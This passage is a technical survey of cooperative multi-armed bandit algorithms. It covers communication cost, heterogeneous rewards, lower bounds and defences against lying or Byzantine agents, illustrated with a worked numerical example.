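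The K² term seems to come mostly from rounding, since there can be K stages and in each the agent may pull every arm once more than its share. If agents choose at random from their lists, K ln T replaces both network terms. This makes almost no difference in the example (138 against 137), but with 100 arms it would reduce their sum from about 10,370 to 1,380.

For worst-case gaps, the Coop-SE bound becomes √(KT ln T / N) plus the same network terms. Barnea and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee every agent on every network regret below order √(KT/N) + √K. The leading terms of the two bounds differ by √(ln T), a factor of 3.7 in the example. The √K term comes from a case where the agents form a line, one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. After √K/10 rounds, an agent has data on at most one arm in a hundred, probably not including the good one. The best possible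 network term is still unknown, but lies between √K and K² + K√(ln T), which are 3.2 and 137 in the example.

### Smaller messages and fewer of them

Coop-SE messages are long because agents forward individual rewards from all over the network. Agents could send totals instead, but a reward that arrived by two routes would then count twice. Barnea and colleagues avoid this by restricting messages to a spanning tree, a selection of links that leaves exactly one route between any two agents. Each message can then cover a single arm in about log(NK) bits, roughly 8 in the example. Agents report on the arms in rotation, with start times staggered by distance from the root of the tree, so a total for arm 4 travelling towards the root reaches each agent just as that agent is due to report on arm 4. The regret bound is almost the same as for Coop-SE. But agents still send messages in every round,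 about 38 million in total over the tree's 19 links.

A third version, Coop-SE-Comm-Cost, limits each agent to communicating in about log T rounds. It works in phases of doubling length, and the agents form clusters that grow until one contains every agent. In each phase, the agents pass their totals up to the root of their cluster, the root sends back a list of the arms to keep, and then the agents pull arms without communicating. A million rounds contain about 18 phases, so the group sends fewer than 700 point-to-point messages. The regret bound rises from 199 to about 460, still well below the 1,243 for an agent alone. Barnea and colleagues leave open whether agents can combine short messages with few rounds of communication.

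The root of the final cluster is therefore an aggregator again, and the other agents pull whichever arms it lists.

### One agent explores and the rest copy it

Agents can also leave exploration to a single agent. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) introduced this approach, called Decentralized Parsimonious Exploration, for agents who get no reward when they pull the same arm. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Proutiere and colleagues, 2020) adapted it as DPE2 to the problem studied here, where agents may share an arm and pass messages along a network.

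Under DPE2, one agent acts as leader. It tracks the arm with the highest average so far and every other arm whose upper confidence bound exceeds that average. It tests those other arms until none remains, then updates its choice of best arm. The followers don't explore. They pull the leader's current choice, so they need a message only when that choice changes. An honest leader's choice eventually stops changing. Wang, Proutiere and colleagues therefore prove that the expected number of bits sent is finite however long the run, and that group regret approaches the best possible rate.

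The number of messages, though finite, may still be large. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023) gives it as order K²N²/Δ², or 4 million in the example. The leader also incurs nearly all the regret. At the Lai and Robbins optimum, its regret over the run would be about 610 and the followers' almost zero, whereas an even split would give each agent about 30. Yang and colleagues point out that uneven regret matters in a drone swarm, where one badly performing drone can crash into the others.

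The number of explorers can also be between one and 20. In *One More Step Towards Reality*, Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues (2021) assign exploration to a set of agents chosen so that every other agent is close to at least one of them. A complete network needs only one explorer, while a ring of 20 needs seven if every other agent must be next to one. They designed the method for messages that may contain errors of up to ε, but its protection is limited because the regret bound includes a term of order NTKε. In the example, this term reaches the group's maximum possible loss of 2 million once ε is 0.01.

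### An agent in the server's place

Wang, Hu and colleagues had already reduced communication to almost nothing in 2019 with DEMAB, a protocol that uses a server. The agents first learn alone for T/(NK) rounds (5,000 in the example) and drop any arms that are clearly bad. They then continue in phases. If more arms than agents remain, the agents divide the arms among themselves and report only their best averages. Otherwise, the server keeps the list of remaining arms, divides the pulls among the agents, collects the averages and decides which arms to drop.

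The agents send of order N log(NK) numbers in expectation, regardless of the length of the run. In the example, this is about 106 numbers, compared with N²T, or 400 million, for immediate sharing. Worst-case group regret is of order √(NKT log T), which is near the optimum. Another version has a regret bound that depends on the gaps, and its agents send N log T numbers, or about 276.

They also prove that a protocol with expected communication below N/3000 can do no better, in order of magnitude, than agents who never communicate. The necessary communication therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the bound is weak for small groups. For 20 agents, the threshold is an average of one number every 150 runs.

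With its published constants, DEMAB would incur more regret in the example than agents who never communicate. In phase l, the agents pull each surviving arm 4^(l+3) ln(NKT) times, and the server drops arms whose averages are more than 2^(−l) below the best. A gap of 0.1 first exceeds that threshold in phase 4. By the end of that phase, the agents have pulled each inferior arm about 416,000 times, for a group regret of 374,000. Without communication, 20 agents are guaranteed a group regret of at most 199,000. Smaller constants would presumably work in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

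Wang, Hu and colleagues note that a network without a server can run the protocol by appointing one of the agents as the server. This solves the communication problem, but the other agents must still trust the appointed agent as they would a server.

### Few messages without a permanent leader

Agents without a leader can save nearly as many messages by sending them only when they have something new to report. In UCB-TCOM, which Yang and colleagues use as a benchmark, agents wait to report on an arm until they have enough new samples of it, and they do not broadcast their results for the best arm directly. The message count is of order KN log log T.

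Yang and colleagues' own protocol, DoE-bandit, removes the message count's dependence on T. That count is of order KN log(1/Δ), and each agent's regret is of order R/N. All agents keep the same list and pull the same arm at the same time. After each exchange, they hold a common average for the arm. Between exchanges, each agent estimates what the group's average would be if everyone else's new rewards matched its own. If the estimate has moved too far from the common average, the agent calls for an exchange, collects everyone's totals and broadcasts a new average.

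DoE-bandit has an explicit bound, so it can be tested more fully. Two settings control how far an estimate may drift (α) and how often agents check it (β, where values nearer 1 mean more frequent checks). With α = 1 and β = 3, the values in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the bound in the example is about 6,000 messages, but the upper bound on regret is higher than the regret from choosing arms at random. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.1, the bound is about 45,000 messages, and the group's regret is at most about 69,300, roughly a third of the figure for separate learners. (Both calculations set the permitted error probability at 1/T⁴, which makes the remaining terms of the theorem negligible.) In the experiments, with 50 agents, 100 arms and reward rates from advertising data, DoE-bandit needed the fewest messages of the six algorithms tested, but its group regret was higher than that of DPE2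 and UCB-TCOM.

| Protocol | Who combines the reports | Order of communication | In the example, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate sharing | every agent | N²T numbers | 400,000,000 |
| Coop-SE | every agent | NT broadcasts | 20,000,000 |
| DPE2 | nobody; the leader explores alone | K²N²/Δ² messages | 4,000,000 |
| UCB-TCOM | every agent | KN log log T messages | 530 |
| DoE-bandit | whichever agent calls the exchange | KN log(1/Δ) messages | 460 |
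| DEMAB | the server, or an agent in its place | N log(NK) numbers | 106 |

"Constant" communication in this literature means constant for a fixed gap. Barnea and colleagues observe that if the gap shrinks as a power of 1/T, log(1/Δ) is of order log T. Two equally good arms are harder still, because no amount of data will separate them. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) notes that protocols with fewer than order log T broadcasts rely on a unique best arm, and that nobody knows whether so few are enough without one. Its algorithm, MA-BARBAT, uses N log(NT) broadcasts, about 340 in the example. The algorithm still divides individual regret by the number of agents and tolerates a limited amount of reward corruption.

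Other recent work has also changed the conditions more than the message counts. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (2025) bounds group regret, individual regret and communication together for agents who get nothing when they choose the same arm. *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) establishes a minimum number of bits for a learner that receives only one bit per batch of pulls. Identifying one of 10 arms takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the learner is still guessing for the first few batches even if the rewards contain no noise.

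### If the leader lies

Decentralised designs often bring back a central role because it saves messages. If 19 agents send their totals to one agent, which adds them up and replies, an exchange takes 38 point-to-point messages, compared with 380 if all 20 agents message each other directly. The saving disappears if agents can broadcast, since both methods then take 20 broadcasts, but with point-to-point messages a hub is hard to improve on.

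A lying hub can do great damage with a single announcement. Suppose three of the 20 agents are dishonest and one of them leads under DPE2. The leader announces that one of the 0.5 arms is the best and never sends another message. The 17 honest agents pull that arm for the rest of the run and lose 100,000 each, as they would to a lying server, or 1.7 million in total. They can't detect the lie, because each sees an average reward of 0.5, which is the arm's true mean reward, and none of them pulls any other arm. The leader's silence gives them no reason for suspicion either, because an honest leader that had found the best arm would also stop sending messages.

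Choosing the leader at random does not help enough. The chance of picking a liar is 3 in 20, and the honest agents' expected loss from that possibility alone is 255,000, more than the 169,000 guaranteed if each learned independently.

Protocols without a leader have a similar weakness, but more agents can exploit it. Under Coop-SE, an agent drops any arm that a neighbour reports as dropped, without checking the evidence. One false notice about the 0.6 arm, from any agent, would travel round the ring of 20 in ten rounds, and every honest agent would again lose about 100,000. DoE-bandit agents accept such notices too. Under DPE2, a dishonest follower has no influence on the leader's estimates, so the protocol fails only if the leader lies.

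An honest agent can mislead the group if an attacker alters the rewards it observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this attack on a single agent. Under DPE2, altering the leader's rewards is enough to make the whole group pull the worst arm almost all the time. Under UCB-TCOM, and under a protocol that shares every reward, altering any one agent's rewards is enough. The total alteration required grows only as K log T and does not increase with the number of agents.

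## When agents see different rewards

The protocols so far assume that each arm has the same expected reward for every agent. An agent that lost contact with the others could then run UCB1 on its own rewards and would still find the best arm, but more slowly. This does not work when rewards differ between agents and the group wants the arm that is best on average across all of them. *Doubly Adversarial Federated Bandits* (Yi and Vojnovic, 2023) gives the example of countries that cooperate to find a drug that works for patients everywhere. One country's trials may favour a drug that does badly elsewhere.

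The literature calls rewards heterogeneous when they differ between agents. Each agent has its own mean reward for each arm, and an arm's global mean is the average of these over the agents. Gaps and regret are defined using global means, so an agent's regret depends on how its chosen arm performs across the group, although the agent observes only its own rewards.

### Two agents and two arms

Suppose that two agents, A and B, have these mean rewards:

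| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

Arm 1's reward is higher by 0.1 on average. If B learns alone, it finds that arm 2 gives it a higher reward, settles on that arm and loses 0.1 in nearly every round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. Collecting more data makes B more certain of this wrong choice.

A cleverer rule would not help. If A's means were 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the averages would be 0.4 and 0.5, and arm 2 would be better. B's own rewards look the same in both cases, so without messages B pulls arm 1 equally often in both. Each pull picks the worse arm in one of the two cases and adds 0.1 to B's regret there. B's regrets in the two cases therefore add up to 100,000, so at least one is 50,000 or more.

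Xu and Klabjan (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit Regret Complexity and Optimality*, prove the general result that regret on a disconnected network can grow in proportion to the length of the run. Their preprint, *Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), gives two constructions, which are simplest when a single agent is cut off from the rest.

An agent that is isolated from the others may use an algorithm that learns the best arm for its own rewards, even if another arm is better on average across all agents. Suppose there are 20 agents, one of them isolated. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5 to each of the 19 connected agents and nothing to the isolated one, while arm 2 gives 1 to the isolated agent and nothing to the others. The average reward across all agents is 0.475 for arm 1 and 0.05 for arm 2. The isolated agent learns to pull arm 2, so it loses 0.425 per round,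 measured by that average.

The second construction applies to every algorithm. Arm 2 always gives every agent a reward of 0.5. Arm 1 gives the isolated agent 0.5, and a coin toss before the run determines whether the arm gives the other 19 agents 1 or 0 in every round. The isolated agent can learn nothing about the toss, so its expected regret over a million rounds is 237,500, whichever arms it chooses.

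Both results depend on measuring regret by global means, as the proofs do. The preprint's definition instead counts each agent's own mean reward. Under that definition, the first example would have negative regret, because the isolated agent earns more from arm 2 than any agent earns from arm 1.

### Learning in blocks

A connected network makes learning possible again, even if an adversary chooses a separate reward for every agent, arm and round before the run begins. Regret is measured against the single arm with the best average reward over all agents and rounds. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, by Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi, establishes how much regret the network adds. The paper uses losses between 0 and 1, where each loss is 1 minus the reward.

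Agents in this setting choose arms at random, with probabilities that they adjust as they learn. To get an unbiased estimate of each arm's loss, an agent divides the loss it observes by its probability of pulling that arm, and records 0 for every other arm. If an arm has a loss of 0.5 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.01, the estimate is 50 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, so it equals the true loss on average but varies widely around it.

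This noise was a problem for FedExp3, the earlier algorithm of Yi and Vojnovic. Its agents average their estimates with neighbours and adjust their probabilities in every round. One round of averaging is far too little to spread an estimate of 50 evenly, so the agents base their probabilities on quite different estimates. FedExp3 keeps the estimates smaller by making agents pull arms uniformly at random in a fraction of rounds of order T^(−1/3), which increases their regret. Its regret bound is of order ρ^(−1/3)(KT)^(2/3), where ρ is the spectral gap. For the ring in the running example, this bound is about 145,000 per agent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

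Qiu and colleagues separate learning from communication by dividing the run into blocks of B rounds. In each block, an agent

1. keeps its probabilities fixed and draws an arm from them in every round,
2. adds up its loss estimates from the current block without sharing them,
3. averages the previous block's totals with its neighbours, using accelerated gossip, until all agents hold nearly the same numbers,
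4. passes the result to its own learning algorithm at the end of the block.

DDUCB also waits for old observations to mix while it collects new ones. Here the wait turns the network problem into an ordinary bandit problem with delayed feedback. Losses from block 1 spread during block 2 and are ready for use in block 3, so each agent can run two copies of a standard learning algorithm, one for the odd blocks and one for the even blocks. Each copy gets the results of its last choice before it makes the next, so neither has to handle delayed feedback. Both copies give each arm a probability proportional to exp(−η × its estimated total loss), where η controls how quickly they react.

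The agents still need protection against huge estimates, but only a little. In each round, an agent ignores its learning algorithm with probability 1/T and picks an arm at random. This happens about once per agent in the whole run. Every arm then has a probability of at least 1/(KT), so no single estimate exceeds KT, or 10 million in the example. With accelerated gossip, agents can remove even errors of this size in a number of rounds proportional to ln(KT)/√ρ.

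### The price of the network

The regret rate follows from the block length. A learner that sees the losses of all arms, and makes T choices with losses of up to 1, has regret of order √T. With blocks it makes only T/B choices, but each can have a loss of up to B, so the regret is of order B√(T/B) = √(BT). Since B is of order 1/√ρ, ignoring logarithms, the network contributes ρ^(−1/4)√T to the regret. Each agent sees only the loss of the arm it pulled, which adds the noise described above. Averaging over N agents divides the variance of this noise by N, so bandit feedback contributes √(KT/N).

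For the example, suppose that the global means remain 0.6 and 0.5 but individual agents' means may differ. The rate, and the guarantee with its constants, are then as follows for each agent:

| | Complete network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the network, ρ^(−1/4)√T | 1,000 | 2,350 |
| Price of bandit feedback, √(KT/N) | 710 | 710 |
| Prescribed block length B | 340 | 1,880 |
| Guaranteed maximum regret | 79,000 | 186,000 |

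Most of the regret on the ring comes from the network. Even a single learner that saw every agent's losses immediately would have regret of order √T against an adversary, so the 1,000 for the complete network isn't really due to communication.

The last two rows come from the explicit formulas

B = ln((KT)⁶ √(14N)) / (0.293 √ρ), rounded up, and

regret ≤ 2√(2 ln K · (B + 3K/N) · T) + 10.

The blocks are about 70 times longer than DDUCB's 27-round stages on the same ring because the proof requires agents to agree to within a tiny fraction of estimates that may be as large as 10 million. The guarantee of 186,000 is worse than the 90,000 an agent would lose by choosing arms at random in the example, and it beats random choice only after nearly five million rounds. As with DEMAB, smaller constants might well work in practice. Communication is also heavy, since each agent sends every neighbour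 K numbers in every round. On the ring this amounts to 40 million point-to-point messages containing 400 million numbers, half as many numbers as DDUCB sends.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their rate up to logarithmic factors. The network part of the proof adapts an argument by Yi and Vojnovic, who place two groups of agents far apart and give nonzero losses only to the first. The second group cannot learn about the arms until messages have crossed the network. If that takes d rounds, its agents in effect receive feedback d rounds late, which leads to regret of order √(dT). On the networks used in the proof, d is of order 1/√ρ, so the regret is again of order ρ^(−1/4)√T.

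### A conflicting lower bound

Xu and Klabjan state a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for adversarial rewards on connected networks. They conclude that FedExp3 has the best possible dependence on T and that no algorithm can achieve √T. The 2026 algorithm achieves √T, up to logarithmic factors, on any fixed connected network, so the two results cannot both hold without further conditions.

The 2023 preprint contains two theorems with this bound, and each has to be compared with the newer result separately. One requires the number of agents to grow at least as fast as T^(1/3), on a network such as a long line, which means about 100 agents for a million rounds and 1,000 for a billion. The distance d across the line then also grows as T^(1/3), so √(dT) becomes T^(2/3). The rate of Qiu and colleagues also becomes T^(2/3), because 1/√ρ grows in proportion to the length of the line, so this theorem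 is compatible with their result. It shows that regret grows as T^(2/3) if the network keeps getting longer, but it doesn't apply when the number of agents stays fixed, at 20 for example, and only the number of rounds grows.

The second theorem does conflict with the upper bound of Qiu and colleagues. It claims the same T^(2/3) lower bound with only T^(2/15) agents, which is about 6 for a million rounds and 16 for a billion. For that many agents on a line, the upper bound is of order T^(17/30), or about T^0.57, ignoring logarithmic factors.

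The fault seems to lie in the preprint's proof. In its example, arm 2 gives every agent in one group a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Arm 1 does the same, except that from time to time it gives a randomly selected agent in the group a slightly higher probability of reward. Agents outside the group receive nothing from either arm. Arm 1 is thus never worse than arm 2, so an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret, and the example cannot force regret on every algorithm. The proof sums the probability that one agent pulls arm 1 over all possible identities of the favoured agent, and wrongly takes the total to be 1. A sum over different arms would equal 1, but this sum counts the same probability repeatedly.

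The √T rate therefore holds for a fixed network, and the T^(2/3) rate applies only to networks whose diameter grows quickly with the length of the run.

### Random networks and fixed means

Regret can be much lower if each agent's mean rewards stay fixed. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for unreliable networks that grows only as ln T. A fixed base network determines which agents can ever communicate, and in each round each of its links works with probability p, independently of the others. The network may be disconnected in any round. An earlier algorithm for random networks, DrFed-UCB, had a guarantee only for p above 1/2, and p had to be close to 1 for large groups or long runs.

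Their algorithm, Gossip Successive Elimination, has each agent pull the arm it has pulled least often among those still on its list. For each arm, the agent also keeps an estimate z of the global mean, which it updates in every round by

new z = weighted average of its own and its reachable neighbours' z + change in its own average reward.

DDUCB gives more weight to agents with more pulls. That would be wrong here because the global mean weights every agent equally, however often each has pulled the arm. Agents must instead average their sample means with equal weight.

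As under Coop-SE, an agent drops arms on its own evidence or because a neighbour has dropped them. The confidence interval has one part for random variation in the rewards and another for incomplete mixing, and both shrink as the agent pulls the arm more often. Each agent's regret is at most

Σ [64 ln T/(NΔ) + 16(√N + τ)] + KL + 3KNΔ_max,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ_max is the largest gap. The mixing time τ is 2N ln T/(pλ), rounded up. Here λ is the base network's algebraic connectivity, another measure of how well connected it is, which equals 20 on the complete network and 0.098 on the ring. L allows for the wait until an agent has heard from all the others, and on a complete network it is about 2 ln(NT)/ln(1/(1 − p)).

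| Probability that a link works (complete network) | Expected point-to-point messages | Bound on regret per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 million | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 190 million | 13,200 |
| 0.1 | 38 million | 47,800 |

Halving the traffic raises the bound by about half, and even at p = 0.1 it stays below the 90,000 for random choice. On the ring, the bound is useless for a run of this length, because it is about 818,000 per agent even if every link always works, and no agent can lose more than 100,000. Much of this may be due to loose analysis. Liu and colleagues argue informally that a ring should add group regret of order N²/p, because information takes about N/p rounds to travel round it, but their bound grows as N⁴/p. Their proved lower bound covers only the regret that a central server would also incur. Qiu and colleagues list the best possible rate for fixed, heterogeneous means as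 an open problem.

Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with DrFed-UCB over 10,000 rounds, on a complete base network with p = 0.9, and repeated each run 20 times. One test used 16 agents and 5 arms with artificial rewards. The other used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 20 users as the agents and 5 genres as the arms. Their algorithm had lower regret in both tests, and its regret almost stopped growing once the algorithm had dropped most of the inferior arms. In further tests that varied p and the base network, regret fell as p rose and was lowest on the complete network.

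The artificial rewards, however, are a weak test of heterogeneity. Each agent's mean rewards are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, all multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 specific to that agent. The agents differ in how much they earn, but they all rank the arms in the same order, so each could have found the best arm alone. The MovieLens test is more informative because users may prefer different genres.

*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models* (2025) obtains regret of order log T for agents grouped into clusters, with rewards that differ between clusters. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) let each pull return several kinds of reward and replace elimination with a UCB rule. Their bound on group regret includes a term of order N³ log T due to reaching consensus. This result needs caution because their uncertainty bonus contains a constant of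 at least 2√N, which is 8.9 for 20 agents. The proof requires the bonus to eventually fall below half the gap, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Honest agents who look like liars

Differences between agents' rewards also make lies harder to recognise. If every honest agent has the same mean for an arm, honest reports move closer together as data accumulates. A report that stays far from the rest is probably false, so discarding the most extreme reports is a sensible defence. When rewards differ, an extreme report may be true and may even determine which arm is best.

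Suppose that all 20 agents are honest. Arm 1 has a mean of 0.5 for 17 of them and 1 for the other three, so its average across agents is 0.575. Arm 2 has a mean of 0.55 for everyone. An agent that expects up to three liars discards the three highest and three lowest reports for each arm. It then estimates arm 1 at 0.5, so it prefers arm 2 and loses 0.025 per round, or 25,000 over the run.

No better filter can solve this. In a second case, the three agents reporting 1 are Byzantine and imitate honest agents perfectly. Only the 17 honest agents count towards the average, so arm 1 is worth 0.5 and arm 2 is better by 0.05. The 17 agents see the same rewards and messages as in the first case, so they must behave the same way in both cases. Whatever they do, each has an expected regret of at least 16,700 in one of the two cases, and this bound grows in proportion to the length of the run.

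Rewards that change over time also cause false alarms. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) describes two agents whose preferences between two arms keep shifting in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel and the same arm remains best on average. A defence that treated a sudden change in an agent's reports as a sign of dishonesty would suspect both agents.

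Hu and colleagues set out to resist corrupted rewards and Byzantine agents together. Both threats are much easier to counter when each arm has the same mean reward for all honest agents. Defences that discard outlying reports rely on these means being equal, or at least differing by less than the gap between the arms.

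## Recommending arms and blocking bad advisers

An agent often cannot check whether a number it receives is false, but it can test a recommended arm by pulling it. In some protocols, agents therefore send only the name of an arm, without rewards, averages or counts, and each agent learns from its own results whose advice to take. As before, each arm has the same mean reward for every agent.

*A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) credits Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005) with introducing the multi-agent bandit problem. Their paper, *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, already allowed for Byzantine users. If a constant fraction of users are honest, its algorithm quickly reduces the average regret per honest user to an arbitrarily small constant.

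### Dividing the arms among honest agents

The robust protocols grew out of one for honest agents, which Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2020), in *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits*, designed to keep both regret and communication low. At the start, the agents divide the arms among themselves. Each agent receives a "sticky" set of about K/N arms, which it keeps for the whole run, and two temporary arms, which it may later exchange. These arms make up its active set, and it pulls no others. The run consists of phases that grow longer. In each phase, an agent

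1. runs UCB on its active set, using only rewards it has received itself,
2. asks a randomly chosen neighbour for advice when the phase ends,
3. hears the name of the arm that this neighbour pulled most often during the phase,
4. adds that arm to its active set if it is not already there, and drops whichever temporary arm it pulled less often.

The arm that UCB pulls most in a long phase is usually the best one available to it, so advice becomes more reliable as the phases lengthen.

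*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) illustrates the process with three agents and six arms, of which arm 1 is the best. Agent A has sticky arms 1 and 2 and temporary arms 3 and 6, and wrongly estimates that arm 3 is the best. At the end of the phase, it asks for a recommendation and receives arm 5. It has pulled arm 6 less than arm 3, so it drops arm 6 and continues with arms 1, 2, 3 and 5. Meanwhile, another agent drops arm 1, which it held as a temporary arm. Arm 1 is not lost, because A can never drop a sticky arm. Once A has enough data, it pulls arm 1 most and recommends it to any agent that asks, and those agents recommend it in turn. When all three agents recommend arm 1, their active sets stop changing, and each agent has three inferior arms to explore instead of five.

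Over a long run, each agent's regret is therefore about the same as in a much smaller bandit problem. If S is K/N rounded up, an agent ends up with S + 2 arms, and each of the S + 1 inferior arms adds at most 4α ln T / Δ to its regret. The parameter α sets the size of the UCB bonus, √(α ln t / n). UCB1 uses α = 2, but Chawla and colleagues' theorem requires α above 3.

In the running example, S is 1, and each of the 10 arms is sticky for two of the 20 agents. An active set has three arms, two of them inferior. With α = 4, those two arms contribute at most 4,420 to an agent's regret. The comparable figure is 19,900 for an agent that explores all nine inferior arms with the same bonus, and 9,950 for UCB1. The reduction is much less than twentyfold because an active set cannot have fewer than three arms. With 1,000 arms, an active set would have 52, close to the ideal of K/N = 50. Chawla and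 colleagues also prove that no protocol can reduce long-run regret by more than a factor of order N, even if every agent sees everything the others do.

The second part of the bound covers the time before the best arm has reached every agent. It does not grow with T, but it is too large to be informative here. If phases end at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the published formula gives more than 10 billion in the example, although no agent can lose more than 100,000 in a million rounds. The network's contribution to this part is about 28 times as large on the ring as on the complete network. In simulations with 15 or 25 agents, however, Chawla and colleagues found that agents on both kinds of network had less regret than agents learning alone. Agents still gained substantially when they asked for advice only about log₂ t times in t rounds.

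The agents communicate very little. A million rounds contain 1,000 phases of this kind, so the 20 agents receive 20,000 recommendations of 4 bits each. Including requests, they send 40,000 point-to-point messages, compared with 20 million broadcasts in DDUCB. If each phase is instead twice as long as the one before, the agents need only about 400 recommendations.

### One liar cancels the gain

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that even one Byzantine agent can defeat this protocol just by recommending a random arm whenever another agent asks. If one of the 20 agents is Byzantine, an honest agent consults it in one phase out of 19 and receives a recommendation for a particular arm from it in one out of 190. Over 1,000 phases, the Byzantine agent therefore recommends each inferior arm to that honest agent about five times.

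Whenever an inferior arm enters the active set, UCB eventually pulls it until it has on the order of ln T / Δ² samples. The liar keeps bringing back all the inferior arms, so each honest agent eventually explores them all. Each agent's regret is therefore of order K ln T / Δ, the same as without cooperation, however many honest agents there are.

The damage is still limited, unlike in the protocols with a leader, because each agent's estimates come entirely from its own rewards. Once an agent has found the best arm, liars can waste its time on the other nine, but they cannot convince it that an arm with a mean reward of 0.5 has a mean of 0.6. Under DPE2, a lying leader could make every honest agent lose 100,000 in reward.

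### Blocking advisers whose arms do badly

Each agent can protect itself by no longer consulting neighbours whose advice turns out badly. Under the rule of Vial and colleagues, an agent tries a recommended arm in the next phase, phase j. If it pulls another arm most often in that phase, it blocks the adviser until phase j^η, where η is a constant greater than 1. With η = 2, the value used in their experiments, an agent that catches bad advice in phase 10 ignores the adviser until phase 100. If the adviser gives bad advice again soon afterwards, the next block lasts until after phase 10,000, which a million-round run never reaches.

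Vial and colleagues compare their blocking rule with websites that suspend users for longer after repeated violations, such as Stack Exchange, where suspensions last 7, 30 and then 365 days. Under their rule, however, the length of a block depends only on the phase in which it starts, not on the adviser's record, so even a first mistake late in the run leads to a long block.

Blocking bad advisers permanently from the start would also cut off honest agents, who make mistakes too, especially early on. The best arm can spread only if honest agents listen to one another again, so early blocks are short. Later, when honest agents all know the best arm and recommend nothing else, long blocks leave each liar only a few chances to promote an inferior arm. Between these two stages, liars may still get many bad arms tried, but that period is so short compared with the whole run that it adds little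 to long-run regret.

For n honest and m Byzantine agents on a complete network, the resulting regret is of order (K/n + m) ln T / Δ per honest agent. In the example, K/n + m is 10/17 + 3, so each honest agent has to learn about the equivalent of 3.6 arms instead of 10. Each extra Byzantine agent adds about one arm, because it can make honest agents keep exploring a constant number of bad arms. The advantage over learning alone disappears once m reaches K(1 − 1/n), or 9.4 here. Vial and colleagues suspect that the dependence on m is unavoidable, because a Byzantine agent can give good advice until late in the run and then start to mislead.

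The constants make the benefit smaller. With η = 2, the theorem counts m + 2 inferior arms three times each and S + 1 others once, up to a maximum of all K − 1. If there are 17 honest agents and every inferior arm has the same gap, the figures are:

| Byzantine agents | K/n + m, with 10 arms | Inferior arms in the bound, with 10 arms | Inferior arms in the bound, with 100 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
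| 1 | 1.6 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 9 | 22 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 9 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 (the maximum) | 9 | 99 |
| Agent alone | 10 | 9 | 99 |

With 10 arms and at least one liar, the proved bound therefore guarantees no improvement over learning alone. The figure of 3.6 describes how regret scales, and it becomes a guarantee only when there are many more arms than liars. The part of the bound that does not depend on T is again enormous, and its explicit formula gives about 3 × 10³⁷ in the example.

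This approach can still help when liars outnumber honest agents, which is unusual among robust protocols. Methods that filter numerical reports generally need an honest majority. With K = 1,000 arms, n = 10 honest agents and m = 100 liars, K/n + m is 200, a fifth of the 1,000 arms an agent faces alone.

To choose the size of their sticky sets, the honest agents do need to know roughly how many of them there are, and at least one of them must have the best arm in its set. If three of the 20 agents in the example, chosen at random, are liars, the chance that they include both agents with the 0.6 arm in their sticky sets is 1.6%. That arm could then disappear permanently from every honest agent's active set, and each honest agent could lose up to 100,000 in reward. Larger sticky sets reduce this risk. If each of the 17 honest agents keeps three arms chosen at random, the chance that all of them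 miss the best one is about 0.2%.

### When honest agents block each other

On a complete network, every agent can hear about the best arm directly from an agent that has it in its sticky set. On other networks, the recommendation must pass from neighbour to neighbour, and one mistaken block can interrupt it. Vial and colleagues (2022) constructed a case in which a single dishonest agent exploits this to delay the spread of the best arm for an extremely long time.

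The honest agents form a line, and the liar is connected to all of them. There are as many arms as honest agents, and rewards are noiseless. With eight honest agents, arm 1 gives a reward of 1, arms 2, 3 and 4 give 0.933, 0.929 and 0.867, and arms 5 to 8 give 0. Agents 5 to 8, on the right of the line, start with only arms that give 0. Phase j ends at round j², and η is 2.

Suppose that agent 5 happens to consult only the liar for the first 255 phases. The liar recommends arms that agent 5 already has and is about to pull most, so it never gets blocked, and no news from the left half of the line reaches the right half. The attack then proceeds as follows:

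- In phase 256, the liar tells agent 6 about arm 4. Agent 6 next consults agent 5, which honestly recommends a worthless arm because it knows no better. Agent 6 finds arm 4 far superior and blocks agent 5 until phase 258², or 66,564.
- As that block ends, the liar tells agent 7 about arm 3. Agent 7 consults agent 6, which can offer nothing better than arm 4, and blocks it until about phase 4.4 billion.
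- The liar then tells agent 8 about arm 2, and agent 8 blocks agent 7 until about phase 2 × 10¹⁹.

The barrier moves along the line just ahead of the best arm. A block that begins in phase j lasts until roughly phase j², so the delay grows doubly exponentially with the number of agents. An ordinary rumour, by contrast, takes order log n time to spread through a complete network and order n time to spread along a line.

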